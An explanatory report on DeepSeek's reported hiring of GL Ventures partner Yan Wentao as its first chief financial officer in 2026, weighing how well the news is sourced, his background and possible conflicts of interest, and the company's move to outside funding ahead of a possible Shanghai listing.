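# DeepSeek's first chief financial officer: the hiring of Yan Wentao

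## What are DeepSeek and GL Ventures, and what does a chief financial officer do?

In September 2026, news outlets reported that the Chinese artificial-intelligence developer DeepSeek had hired Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture-capital firm GL Ventures, as its first chief financial officer (CFO). A CFO is responsible for a company's accounts, financial controls, fundraising and dealings with investors. Reuters linked the appointment to DeepSeek's preparations for a possible initial public offering (IPO) in Shanghai (*China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO*, AsiaOne, 2026). An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange.

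### DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it

Liang Wenfeng, who came to AI from stock trading, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, in eastern China, in 2023. According to *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025), he studied engineering at Zhejiang University, reportedly began writing trading algorithms soon after finishing his master's degree in 2010, and set up the hedge fund High-Flyer with college friends in 2015. A hedge fund pools money from wealthy clients and institutions and trades with it. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning that its staff build statistical models of the market and computers place the trades.

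Those computers link the two businesses. Starting in 2019, High-Flyer bought systems that run on Nvidia's graphics processors, the kind of chip most developers use to train AI models. It became one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 high-end chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. Liang compared the purchase to buying a piano, saying it made sense if you could afford it and had people eager to play. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would expand beyond investment to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. DeepSeek started a month later as a separate research group and became a registered company that July.

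High-Flyer's size gives a rough idea of how much it could spend on DeepSeek. Lazarus puts its portfolio at more than $13.79 billion at the end of 2021 and at a reported $8 billion in early 2025, after losses that followed a regulatory crackdown. For 2025 as a whole, *上市在即，高瓴创投90后合伙人或将出任DeepSeek CFO* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives about 70 billion yuan under management (roughly $10 billion, at 6.8 yuan to the dollar), an average return of 56.6 per cent and gains for clients of about 39.6 billion yuan. The last figure is the first two multiplied together, so it is an estimate, not a reported result. Those gains belong to the clients, and High-Flyer's owners could spend only their fees and whatever they made on their own money in the funds. If the firm kept a fifth of the gains, a common rate among hedge funds, it would have earned about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion)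 in 2025. That is a lot for a laboratory of a few hundred people, but much less than the roughly $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in June 2026, when it first took outside money on a large scale.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its free assistant overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's American store and US companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value within days. DeepSeek had alarmed investors by saying that it trained its latest model in two months for under $6 million, a small fraction of what American rivals were thought to spend. If that was right, the rivals' enormous budgets were perhaps unnecessary. Some experts thought the figure exaggerated or false. The app was something of a departure for DeepSeek. A Reuters profile from the same month, Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, describes a company that had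 deliberately avoided building apps and concentrated on models for other businesses to build on. DeepSeek also gives its models away as "open weights", meaning that anyone may download and run the trained models.

At the end of 2026, DeepSeek's models are cheap, very heavily used and some distance behind the best. On OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, one DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens (short fragments of text used to measure usage) in the last full week of November. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, reports that this was nearly two-fifths of the platform's traffic, but warns that OpenRouter's figures do not show market share because they leave out use through model developers' own services. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks the same model second for ability among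 some 120 large open-weight models. The leader among open-weight models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from DeepSeek's Chinese competitor Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that even Kimi was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale.

### GL Ventures and what its partners do

GL Ventures is the venture-capital arm of Hillhouse Investment, one of the largest investment firms in Asia. Zhang Lei, a Chinese graduate of Yale, started Hillhouse in 2005 with money from the university's endowment, and by early 2020 it managed more than $65 billion, according to Caixin's *Private Equity Giant Hillhouse Sets Up 10 Billion Yuan Venture Fund* (2020). That February, Hillhouse moved its venture business into a new fund under the GL Ventures name. Its twenty-odd team members all came from Hillhouse's existing venture unit, and the fund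 was to operate independently while remaining part of Hillhouse.

GL Ventures covered medicine and medical devices, software and new technology, the consumer internet, and consumer brands. KrASIA's *Hillhouse Capital launches USD 1.4 billion fund to back early-stage startups* reports that it planned to join funding rounds of between 3 million yuan (under half a million dollars) and $30 million. Yan joined GL Ventures in its first year and worked on technology investments, including some in AI developers that compete with DeepSeek. Hillhouse holds no stake in DeepSeek, so the appointment did not put a shareholder's representative in charge of the company's finances.

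"Partner" is the senior rank in such a firm. A venture fund is usually a limited partnership, in which one partner manages the fund and the others, typically endowments, pension funds and rich families, supply the money. People with the title of partner work on the managing side. They look for young companies, decide which to back, and negotiate the price and terms. Afterwards they often sit on the company's board and help it raise its next round. Eventually they have to turn the shares into cash, through a sale of the company or a stock-market listing, because the fund must repay its investors. The firm earns an annual fee and a share of any profit.

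A partner therefore spends a lot of time dealing with chief financial officers as an investor. The partner reads and questions the accounts and forecasts that the CFO's staff prepare, and argues about what the company is worth. This teaches partners a lot about fundraising, but less about closing a company's monthly books.

### The work of a chief financial officer

Much of a CFO's job is the same in any company. Somebody has to record income and spending, pay staff and suppliers, file taxes, and make sure there is enough cash to cover next year's commitments. In a small firm, an accountant can handle nearly all of this. A CFO becomes useful when large expenses compete for the same money and the company has to decide, for example, whether to buy or rent chips, or how many researchers it can hire before it must raise more. If it does need to raise more, the CFO builds the financial forecast,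 opens the records to prospective investors and negotiates alongside the founder.

DeepSeek's advertisement for the post listed conventional requirements that would be familiar to an auditor or corporate controller. According to DoNews' *梁文锋找了个“首席翻译官”* (2026), the company wanted someone who had a strong knowledge of accounting standards and tax policy and could set up compliance and risk controls across the whole business, and it preferred a certified public accountant.

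A listing adds obligations to people the company has never met. Four of them fall largely on the CFO.

- **Audited accounts.** An outside accounting firm tests the company's figures against contracts, invoices and bank records, usually for the past three years. For a company like DeepSeek the dealings with its founder's fund would need particular care. If High-Flyer supplied chips, premises or staff, the accounts have to show on what terms, because otherwise nobody can tell what the laboratory really costs to run.
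- **Internal controls.** These are the rules that stop errors and theft before an auditor has to find them. The engineer who orders a thousand processors, for example, should not also be the person who confirms delivery and approves the payment.
- **Disclosure.** The company publishes a prospectus before the sale, then regular financial reports, and it must announce important events promptly and to everyone at once. A founder can no longer tell one friendly shareholder about a bad quarter over dinner.
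- **Investor relations.** Fund managers and analysts want explanations of results and plans, and the CFO usually gives them, within the limits that the disclosure rules set.

Reuters, in the AsiaOne story, describes the chief financial officer's role before a listing in much the same way and adds capital allocation, which means deciding where the money goes.

Almost none of this applied to DeepSeek between 2023 and early 2026. Liang controlled both the laboratory and the fund that paid for it, so he didn't need forecasts to win funding or a negotiated price for the shares. According to 凤凰网, High-Flyer's money let DeepSeek bypass fundraising, valuation and investor relations and focus on its models. Revenue mattered little as well. Another 凤凰网 article, *DeepSeek CFO即将到岗，梁文锋终于还是捡起了芝麻* (2026), recalls an internal talk in which Liang said that there were watermelons further on and that what lay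 in front might only be sesame seeds. A company that isn't pursuing small, immediate revenue can get by with bookkeepers.

DeepSeek advertised publicly for a CFO as early as February 2025, according to DoNews, nineteen months before Yan's appointment and well before the first outside funding round. In June 2026, when the company set out to at least double every department, its website still grouped "CFO", "finance director" and "accounting" under one heading and cashiers under another. This suggests that the finance office was small and that nobody had yet settled how to organize it. Most likely, DeepSeek saw the need for a CFO early but could leave the post empty because it had no outside shareholders to report to until the 2026 funding rounds.

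### Valuations, listings and lock-ups

No exchange quotes a price for a private company, so investors and founders agree on its value each time it takes new investment. They can state this value as a *pre-money* valuation, which is what they judge the company to be worth just before the investment, or as a *post-money* valuation, which is its worth just after.

Suppose a founder owns all 8 million shares of a company, and an investor agrees that the company is worth 400 million yuan before the investment. This pre-money valuation makes each share worth 50 yuan. The investor then pays the company 100 million yuan for 2 million new shares. That cash adds to the company's value, so the post-money valuation is 500 million yuan. The investor owns 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20 per cent. The founder still has 8 million shares, but the founder's stake has fallen from 100 to 80 per cent,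 a reduction that investors call dilution.

Confusing pre-money and post-money valuations gives the wrong ownership share. If the 400 million had been a post-money valuation, the same investment would have bought a quarter of the company. Reuters reported that DeepSeek's June 2026 round raised about $7.4 billion at a post-money valuation of more than $50 billion, so investors in the round bought a little under 15 per cent of the company.

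A valuation of this sort also rests on little evidence. Investors paid for a minority of DeepSeek's shares, and the $50 billion figure is based on the assumption that each of the remaining shares is worth the same.

In an IPO, a company normally issues new shares and receives the proceeds, while a securities firm helps set the opening price and find buyers. Shareholders then trade with one another, so the share price is updated daily instead of being negotiated occasionally. DeepSeek reportedly plans to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Reuters reported in September that the company had hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to prepare for the listing.

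Early investors usually cannot sell on the first day of trading. A *lock-up* bars them from selling for a fixed period, which may be set by the exchange's rules or by a contract they signed when they invested. It prevents a rush of selling when the public can first buy shares, and it exposes insiders to the same price as everyone else for a while. The investor in the example above paid 50 yuan a share for 2 million shares. If trading opens at 90 yuan, the investor has a gain of 80 million yuan on paper. But if a one-year lock-up prevents the investor from selling and the price has dropped to 40 yuan by the time it ends, that gain has become a loss of 20 million yuan.

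## What was reported about the hire, and how well is it established?

The appointment became public in mid-September 2026, when Reuters and several Chinese outlets, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to hire Yan. There is little reason to doubt that plan. Nine days after the first of these stories, outlets reported that he had started work. That is probably true too, but nearly all of these later reports copy one short item without explaining where it came from.

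### From August talk to the first reports

The earliest date given for the story, mid-August, rests on one reporter's recollection in 投资界's *梁文锋招到CFO* (2026), an article in an online publication about venture capital. Writing in September, the reporter recalled that people in the business had begun saying about a month earlier that DeepSeek's new CFO would come from Hillhouse and would most probably be Yan. Investors were well placed to hear this, because DeepSeek was negotiating its second funding round at the time and the heads of several funds had talked to Liang about the CFO post.

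Three outlets reported on the hire on Monday 14 September. At 10:49 a.m. 凤凰网 carried an article from an account called Top华人科创社, which had "learned" that Yan might join DeepSeek and would start soon if nothing unusual happened. The writer did not explain how the account had learned this. A few lines later, the article treated the hire as complete and mentioned "CFO in place" alongside CITIC Securities' arrival as the adviser on the listing.

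The business site Huxiu reposted the 投资界 story at 14:34. The story had first appeared on WeChat, possibly earlier that day, so it isn't clear which of the two accounts came first. After speaking to several people, the reporter concluded that the appointment was not yet final but that many in venture capital already took it for granted that Yan would get the job. Others reacted as though the matter was too far above them to know anything about.

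凤凰网's own technology desk published the most solid of the three stories at 17:52. Citing "multiple independent sources", it said Yan was the person closest to being the final choice and was already going through the formalities of leaving GL Ventures. The reported departure is the strongest evidence in the story because colleagues would see a resignation, while someone can be the favourite for months without anything happening. The desk asked DeepSeek about the appointment but had received no answer when it published.

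None of the three reports credits another, so they appear to be separate accounts, but it is hard to judge how independent they are. China's venture capital community is small, and one well-informed person could have started a rumour that reached all three newsrooms by different routes. 凤凰网 called its sources independent, but readers cannot check this.

Copies of the 凤凰网 report began to appear the same evening. *消息称高瓴创投合伙人严文韬有望加入 DeepSeek，担任首席财务官* (杨, 2026), published at 20:46, repeats the report almost word for word and credits 凤凰网. It adds some background on DeepSeek's first funding round but nothing new about the hire.

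### What Reuters reported

The Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried on the morning of 15 September, cites two people with knowledge of the matter. Reuters withheld their names because they "were not authorised to speak publicly". News agencies generally use this phrase for people who work for one of the parties or for its advisers, who would know more than investors repeating rumours. Reuters took Yan's year of birth and his link to the AI developer MiniMax from Zero2IPO, the group behind 投资界, but it did not rely on the Chinese press for the hire itself. The story is therefore another account of the plan, and probably the best one, though its two sources could be among those who had spoken to 凤凰网 the day before.

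DeepSeek and Hillhouse did not immediately respond to Reuters, which also could not immediately reach Yan. The lack of comment is weak evidence for or against the report, because "immediately" may cover only a few hours and a company still completing a senior hire has good reason to keep quiet.

Reuters wrote that DeepSeek "plans to hire" Yan, referred to his "planned appointment", and said what the move "would" mean for the company. Its headline, however, used "hires". Headlines often use the present tense for upcoming events, but this one gave many readers the impression that Yan already had the job. Chinese headlines also presented the hire as complete when their articles did not. One example is *梁文锋CFO到位！投过智谱MiniMax* (Jay, 2026), a chatty piece from the technology outlet QbitAI that relies on Reuters for the news.

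| Source | Headline | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 投资界, 14 September | Liang has recruited a CFO | The post is not yet completely filled |
| 凤凰网 technology desk, 14 September | The CFO is about to start work | Yan is the closest to being the final choice |
| AsiaOne, from Reuters, 15 September | DeepSeek "hires" a dealmaker | DeepSeek "plans to hire" Yan |
| Jay, 15 September | Liang's CFO is in place | The first CFO may really be coming |

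The headlines alone on 15 September suggested that Yan was already in the job, six days before the earliest start date in any account.

Some writers were more careful. Hess (2026) writes in *DeepSeek to hire its first CFO as it aims for public listing* that DeepSeek is "reportedly set to hire" Yan, and discusses what would follow "if the appointment takes place". The Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes published the article on 16 September. *梁文锋找了个“首席翻译官”*, an essay that the outlet 字母榜 published on 凤凰网, is even more tentative. It describes the hire as something circulating online and makes its argument conditional on the news being true.

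The same essay obscures where some details came from. It describes Yan's departure from GL Ventures only as a leak, though 凤凰网 had attributed it to several sources. It also credits unnamed foreign media with the claim that Yan would take over closing the current funding round and preparing for a listing. That claim has no identifiable source, because the Reuters story describes only what a CFO typically does before a listing, not Yan's own duties. It may well be true, since these were the two big financial jobs waiting at DeepSeek.

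### Reports that Yan had started work

On Wednesday 23 September, reports changed from saying that Yan "may join" DeepSeek to saying that Yan "has formally joined", and began calling Yan a "former" partner of GL Ventures. The earliest of these reports with a known time is 钛媒体's *高瓴创投原合伙人严文韬正式入职DeepSeek*, from 12:36. It credits 21财经, the online financial news service of the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*.

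Two more versions followed within three hours, one from the financial newswire Cailianshe on 凤凰网 at 14:28 and another on Caijing's website at 15:34. Both credit 21财经 and use the same sentences about Yan's career, including a description of him as the general Liang had picked, so the item counts as one report, however many sites ran it. The copies don't identify 21财经's source, which could have been DeepSeek, Yan, a colleague at either firm, or someone who assumed that the expected move had gone through.

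According to Jay, Yan was an intern reporter on the technology pages of the *21st Century Business Herald* in 2013. That connection may have given the paper unusually direct access to Yan, but nobody has reported that it did.

National Business Daily, another Chinese newspaper, published at 15:38 that Yan had "recently" joined as CFO, without attributing the news to anyone. The rest of the article differs from the 21财经 text and includes remarks Yan made at an investment forum in July, so the paper did some work of its own. But it adds nothing to the 21财经 item about the appointment itself and appeared three hours after the first copy of that item, so counting it as confirmation would be unwise.

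Only one account gives a starting date. 金融界's *DeepSeek大动作！首任CFO到位，芯片大佬拟砸50亿入局* (2026), an article republished from an outlet called 财通社, appeared on the evening of 24 September and says Yan joined on 21 September. It credits Bloomberg, Reuters, *The Information* and the magazine *Caijing* for claims about DeepSeek's funding, accounts and listing plans, but gives no source for the date. 21 September was a Monday, which makes it a natural first day in a new job but also an easy date to guess.

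On 14 September, 凤凰网's sources said Yan was still in the process of leaving GL Ventures. By midday on 23 September, 21财经 reported that he was at DeepSeek. If both reports are right, he changed jobs between those dates. That range is safer to use than 21 September, which is only one of several dates that fit.

### Two mistakes about Yan and the date

Yan is not a Wall Street veteran, though some descriptions call him one. Jay traced his career and found no Wall Street job. Yan graduated from Fudan University in Shanghai in 2013 and joined the investment arm of the Chinese internet company Tencent. He then moved to the investment firm H Capital, and in 2020 to GL Ventures. The 21财经 item and 金融界 list the same three employers. The mistake may have come from the Reuters headline, which used the word "dealmaker", a term English-language newspapers often use for investment bankers in New York.

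Jay's account is less certain on the years before 2013. It draws on old newspaper articles about a Fudan student with the same name who also went into internet investment after graduating. The student is probably Yan, but Jay matched them by name, university and career path, without confirmation from Yan. The articles also say the student spent a period on exchange at Stanford, which would be the closest thing to an American connection.

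The other mistake is in the summary that Huxiu placed above the 投资界 story, which dates the choice of Yan to September 2025 instead of September 2026. The summary also assigns to 2025 the revenue that DeepSeek reportedly earned in the first seven months of 2026. It then contradicts itself by comparing the loss for those seven months with the loss for all of 2025. The wrong year puts the hire before DeepSeek's first outside funding instead of after it, which could mislead anyone who reads only the summary.

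### The missing confirmation

Searches of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no statement from DeepSeek about Yan, no company-register entry naming him, and no public appearance or signature by him as CFO. The searches did not include DeepSeek's own website or the register itself, so either could contain a notice that no journalist has reported.

This silence should not count much against the reports, because DeepSeek has also been silent about other financial matters. As of mid-September, according to 凤凰网, the company had never commented publicly on an IPO, although the press had been writing about one for two months. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, dated 20 November, notes that DeepSeek had still not revealed details of its second funding round. Journalists learned who had invested from updated registration records.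 Those records list the investors in a partnership set up to hold their money, so one would not expect them to name DeepSeek's finance chief.

Yan is just as quiet. National Business Daily reports that he seldom appears in press coverage, and Jay found only one set of public remarks from his years as an investor, made at the July forum about fifty days before the news of his move. If he kept the same habits after changing jobs, ten weeks without a public appearance would be normal.

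The lack of a denial is more informative. The same searches found none from DeepSeek, Hillhouse or Yan. Hillhouse's clients would want to know whether a partner had left. DeepSeek was raising funds, and the new investors would certainly have asked who would run its finances. An uncorrected false report would have been awkward for both firms, even if they could have corrected it privately with their own clients and investors. The 23 September report therefore seems unlikely to have been wrong about Yan joining, but this argument doesn't support the exact date or any particular description of his duties.

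Firmer proof will probably come when DeepSeek lists, because a Chinese company's senior managers sign a declaration in its prospectus and the person responsible for accounting signs the financial statements. DeepSeek was some way from that stage when Yan reportedly arrived. 金融界 noted that on 24 September the securities regulator's public platform had no record of DeepSeek entering pre-listing tutoring, the supervised period in which a securities firm prepares a company to list.

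## Who is Yan Wentao, and why was an investor chosen?

Yan is an investor who, as far as anyone has reported, had never run a company's finances before DeepSeek chose him. He was born in 1991, studied environmental science and engineering at Fudan, and did not train in finance or computing, according to 金融界. After seven years at Tencent's investment arm and H Capital, he moved to GL Ventures in 2020. In September 2026 DoNews described him as a newly promoted partner there, so the promotion was probably recent.

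### The investments credited to him

Chinese reports usually credit Yan with work on six companies. Three of them compete with DeepSeek.

| Company | Business | Competes with DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | TikTok, and the AI assistant Doubao | Yes |
| Zhipu | AI models | Yes |
| MiniMax | AI models | Yes |
| Xiaohongshu | Social media and shopping | Not directly |
| J&T Express | Parcel delivery | No |
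| Webull | Online share trading | No |

ByteDance, which most people outside China know for TikTok, also competes with DeepSeek. Its Doubao app had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, against about 129 million for DeepSeek's app, according to QuestMobile figures that 凤凰网 published. National Business Daily listed ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax in its headline as "competitors" of Liang's that Yan had backed.

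Yan's role in each of these deals is unclear. The item from 21财经 that 钛媒体 carried states only that he "took part in" them, which could describe the analyst who builds the forecast, the colleague who first meets the founder or the partner who argues for the deal in committee. The phrase is good evidence that Yan worked on the deals, but it doesn't establish that he found the companies, negotiated the price, made the decision or sat on a board afterwards. The reports also don't match the six deals to his three employers or give the sums involved.

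There is reason to read the phrase modestly in MiniMax's case. The company was founded in late 2021, so Yan must have worked on it at GL Ventures, probably before he became a partner. According to DoNews, a different Hillhouse investor, Xue Zizhao, was the first to contact MiniMax. Xue joined the company in 2023. Yan may still have done a lot on the deal, but he apparently didn't discover the company.

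Yan's own views are on record only from the July 2026 forum, where he sat on a panel of investors in their thirties, forties and fifties. 证券时报, the newspaper that ran the forum, covered it in *逐浪科技把握未来 70后、80后、90后三代VC复盘心路历程*. Yan said that every wave of technology creates opportunities, but that the window for investments of lasting value is seldom wide. He warned younger investors against simply chasing whatever was popular, and said the hardest part of the job was to keep finding new technical questions while the answers were still uncertain.

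DoNews quotes him more bluntly, saying the best period for investing in each wave is "very short". It also reports that he began studying large models in 2020 and turned to embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines) in 2023. The article in 证券时报 gives neither date. If the 2020 date is right, Yan was looking at large models about two years before ChatGPT made them famous, but this is his own account.

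A venture investor who thinks funding windows are short tries to buy early, and the same belief gives a CFO a reason to sell shares while buyers are keen. The newspaper columnist 陶凤 applied the idea to DeepSeek in 北京商报's *AI明星公司需要“新财务”* (2026), arguing that investors were paying unusual attention to AI companies and that such moments pass quickly.

### The search

DeepSeek first advertised for a CFO in February 2025 and tried again as part of a much larger recruitment drive that it announced on 25 June 2026. Beijing News's *DeepSeek发布招聘信息，包含算法、运维、职能部门等七大类* (2026) lists seven job categories in the announcement, including support departments such as human resources and administration. According to 凤凰网, people in the business began to hear in July that the search for a CFO had restarted, just as DeepSeek was opening talks on its second funding round.

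Yan does not seem to match the conventional finance chief described in DeepSeek's advertisement. DoNews emphasizes this contrast, but it may be smaller than it looks. DeepSeek's website listed the CFO and the accountants under one heading, so whoever wrote the requirements may have had the whole department in mind. An accountancy certificate was only preferred. However, the advertisement did require knowledge of accounting and tax, and nothing in Yan's published career shows that he has it at the level of someone who prepares accounts.

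Over the summer, Liang discussed the post with senior people from several leading Chinese investment firms. 凤凰网 names the firms as 5Y Capital, HongShan (formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital) and Long-Z, but does not name the people. Several industry insiders told the outlet that the candidates had applied as a pretext to talk to Liang and find out about a chance to invest.

That is plausible, because DeepSeek was choosing investors at the time. 金融界 relays reports that the company turned some away and that the round could attract several times the money it was seeking. A fund manager would have welcomed a meeting with Liang even without wanting the job. But the insiders were guessing at the candidates' motives, and a candidate could have wanted both the job and the meeting. Yan's firm held no DeepSeek shares, so people could have suspected him of the same thing until he resigned to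 take the post.

Liang also wanted someone born in the 1990s, according to a person close to DeepSeek who spoke to 凤凰网. Nobody has reported Liang's reasons. DoNews points out that most of DeepSeek's staff are in their twenties and thirties and would find it easy to talk to Yan.

Anyone who met this preference was at most 36. Few people that age have taken a company public as its CFO or become a partner in an accounting firm, but plenty have made partner at a venture fund. If the report is right, Liang had ruled out most experienced finance chiefs before comparing any of them with an investor.

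### What an investor brings

Yan's clearest advantage is that he knows how investors value AI companies. They usually multiply a company's profit or revenue by the ratio at which similar companies trade. DeepSeek makes a loss, and National Business Daily, repeating other press reports, put its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan ($70 million). At that pace, the 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) valuation it sought in its second round is roughly 600 times its annual revenue.

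No ordinary valuation multiple comes close to that figure. Investors have to accept a forecast of how many people will use the models, what they will pay and what the chips will cost, and somebody at DeepSeek has to build that forecast and defend it. 陶凤 wrote that the CFO of such a company must be able to read the "script" as well as the ledger. Yan has spent his career questioning such forecasts, so he should know which claims investors check. He also worked on Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the Chinese companies most comparable to DeepSeek, whose shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

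His skill at raising money is a weaker argument for hiring him, because DeepSeek seems to have had more willing investors than it could use. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of the roughly 51 billion raised in the first round. It is harder to choose among investors and agree on terms that suit a listing without weakening Liang's control, a problem that DoNews expects the new CFO to inherit. Venture investors negotiate terms like these all the time, though usually for the fund rather than the company.

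DoNews also considers Yan's experience with funds that invest in dollars an advantage. That experience would help if DeepSeek wanted foreign shareholders, but its reported backers are mostly Chinese and it plans to list in Shanghai. Of the companies on Yan's list, J&T Express, Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong and Webull in New York. As of late September 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax were still working towards listings on the STAR Market, so Yan had not yet followed any of the six through the whole process that DeepSeek faces.

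One of the first reports of the appointment, carried by 凤凰网, argued that a young partner from a leading fund might suit DeepSeek better than someone with a traditional finance background. It cited two similar moves as evidence. Dai Lidan left the investment firm Capital Today for Xiaohongshu in 2024, and ByteDance hired Jiang Kai, formerly of the American firm Coatue, in September 2026. But both went to run investment teams and, according to the same article, report to a CFO, which is the job DeepSeek gave Yan.

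### Could his staff make up for what he lacks?

DoNews broadly supports the appointment, but it acknowledges that Yan has never been a finance officer and has no management experience. It likens him to the finance chiefs of OpenAI and Anthropic, whom it also regards as dealmakers. The comparison flatters him, because both had already been CFOs at other companies.

Venture partners read accounts for a living, so Yan has relevant experience, but producing accounts is different work. If a customer pays in advance to use a model, somebody has to decide when the payment counts as revenue. If DeepSeek buys a large number of chips, somebody has to decide how many years to spread the cost over, and changing from three years to five can turn a loss into a profit. An investor sees the results of these decisions and may challenge them, but the finance department has to make hundreds of them consistently,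 keep the evidence and explain them to an auditor.

DeepSeek can hire people to do most of this work. A finance director with an auditing background could close the books each month and handle tax. Consultants could write the control procedures, and CITIC Securities would check whether the company was ready to list. The auditor would test the results but could not also prepare the accounts. China's Accounting Law allows this division because it requires an accounting qualification or three years' experience only of the head of the accounting department, not of the executive above. A CFO could therefore concentrate on investors if a strong deputy handled the accounts.

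It is not known whether DeepSeek has such a deputy. The reports on Yan's appointment do not name a finance director or an auditor, and as recently as June the company was advertising for accountants and cashiers. It would need these people soon if it wanted to file for a listing within months, because they would have to put several years of past records in order as well as keep the current ones.

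A deputy also can't take over the CFO's job of telling the founder when the company isn't ready. OpenAI's finance chief reportedly did this in May 2026, when she privately advised delaying its listing. A deputy can bring a problem to Yan, but Yan has to see that it is serious and persuade Liang, who controls more than four-fifths of the company. Someone who has never been responsible for a set of accounts may find it harder to tell a dangerous weakness from a routine one. This is a bigger worry than the bookkeeping, and the public record of his career offers no evidence on it either way.

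### His past backing of DeepSeek's rivals

Most reporters treated Yan's work on competing AI companies as a qualification, though it could also be a conflict of interest. The Reuters story on AsiaOne, for instance, listed MiniMax among his investments and called it a DeepSeek rival, but did not mention a possible conflict.

Part of the concern is that Yan may have learned what MiniMax or Zhipu paid for computing power or intended to charge, since private companies show their investors accounts, forecasts and sometimes technical plans in confidence. How much he learned depends on how deeply he "took part", and such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Both companies have had to publish financial results since they listed in January, and an early investor's special right to private information usually ends at a listing. Hillhouse's venture team reportedly backed both companies, so its staff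 should already have been used to keeping one competitor's secrets from another.

A financial conflict of interest could last longer. Partners in a venture firm normally receive a share of the fund's profits, paid out over many years as the fund sells its holdings, and they often keep some of that share after they leave. If Yan kept a share in a fund that still owns MiniMax or Zhipu stock, he would gain when a competitor's stock price rose. All three companies could soon be seeking money from the same STAR Market investors, which is when his advice on timing and price would matter most. Nobody has reported whether he kept a share, or what DeepSeek pays him. A large enough grant of DeepSeek shares would leave him little reason to favour a rival.

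Hillhouse has no stake in DeepSeek, so Yan does not have to negotiate with his former employer as an existing shareholder. But Hillhouse's known investments in AI developers were in DeepSeek's competitors. National Business Daily notes that Yan never invested in DeepSeek while he was at Hillhouse. That is little evidence of what he thought of the company, because DeepSeek took no outside investors before 2026.

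DoNews infers from the missing stake that shareholder ties played no part and that Liang hired Yan purely for his ability. This goes a little too far, because Tencent, where Yan started his career, put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first round. However, Yan had left years earlier, and nobody has suggested that Tencent influenced the choice.

Neither DeepSeek nor Hillhouse has disclosed any safeguards. The reports on the appointment mention no cooling-off period, no promise about confidential information, no sale of interests in competitors and no rule excluding Yan from particular decisions. Based on the reported dates, any break between the two jobs lasted little more than a week at most. Private agreements may well exist, as confidentiality clauses are routine in contracts at this level. If DeepSeek lists, its prospectus will have to disclose senior managers' outside investments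 that relate to its business, and any interest Yan still has in MiniMax or Zhipu should appear there.

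## Why did DeepSeek begin to take outside money?

For almost three years DeepSeek turned investors away. Then, between June and October 2026, it raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds, including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. Press reports attribute the change to researchers leaving for better pay, the cost of computing power and the shock of a new American model. The departures probably explain why DeepSeek sought investors in April, but the cost of computing power better explains why it raised so much.

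### Share options without an outside price

By the spring of 2026, richer companies were hiring away DeepSeek's researchers. *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) names three who had left. Luo Fuli, who worked on the DeepSeek-V2 model, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025. Guo Daya had reportedly just moved to ByteDance, and Ruan Chong to the driving-software company DeepRoute.ai. A fourth, Wei Haoran, was rumoured to be joining a technology giant that the article does not identify. DeepSeek's salaries were not low, but by industry estimates rivals were offering packages worth at least twice as much.

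Shares can make up much of such a pay package. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, cites a report that Guo's pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options.

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. A researcher with options on 10,000 shares at 10 yuan each would gain 500,000 yuan by using them if the shares were worth 60 yuan each, but only 50,000 yuan if they were worth 15. The researcher therefore needs a good idea of the share price before deciding whether to stay. An industry insider told Liu that the only valuation of DeepSeek was the company's own. No outsider had ever bought shares at that valuation, and there was no obvious buyer for them.

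A funding round gives employees a more believable price for their shares, because investors have paid it. But employees usually can't sell at that price. A stock market listing gives them a daily price and, after any lock-up ends, buyers.

After DeepSeek's first funding round, Bloomberg's estimate of Liang's fortune rose from $16.7 billion to $36 billion, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Most of that increase presumably came from a higher price on shares he already owned. The same price would have made employees' options look more valuable, though the insider who spoke to Liu thought DeepSeek had acted "too late" to keep some of its best people.

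### The first round, April to June

On 17 April the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek planned to raise at least $300 million at a valuation above $10 billion. Selling about 3 per cent of the company in this way would establish a share price but raise very little to spend on chips. *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, in the newsletter crossingriver, states that the plan's main purpose was to price employees' options and that Liang had previously turned down both Tencent and Alibaba. Earlier in 2026 DeepSeek had quickly denied a rumour that Alibaba was interested in investing.

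After DeepSeek opened to outside investors, its valuation rose more than fourfold in about two months. Talks with Tencent and Alibaba pushed it past $20 billion within days, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*. By May it was close to $45 billion. About three weeks after the $300 million plan, crossingriver reported that Liang would invest 20 billion yuan and Tencent 6 billion, and that a state semiconductor fund was in talks to lead the round.

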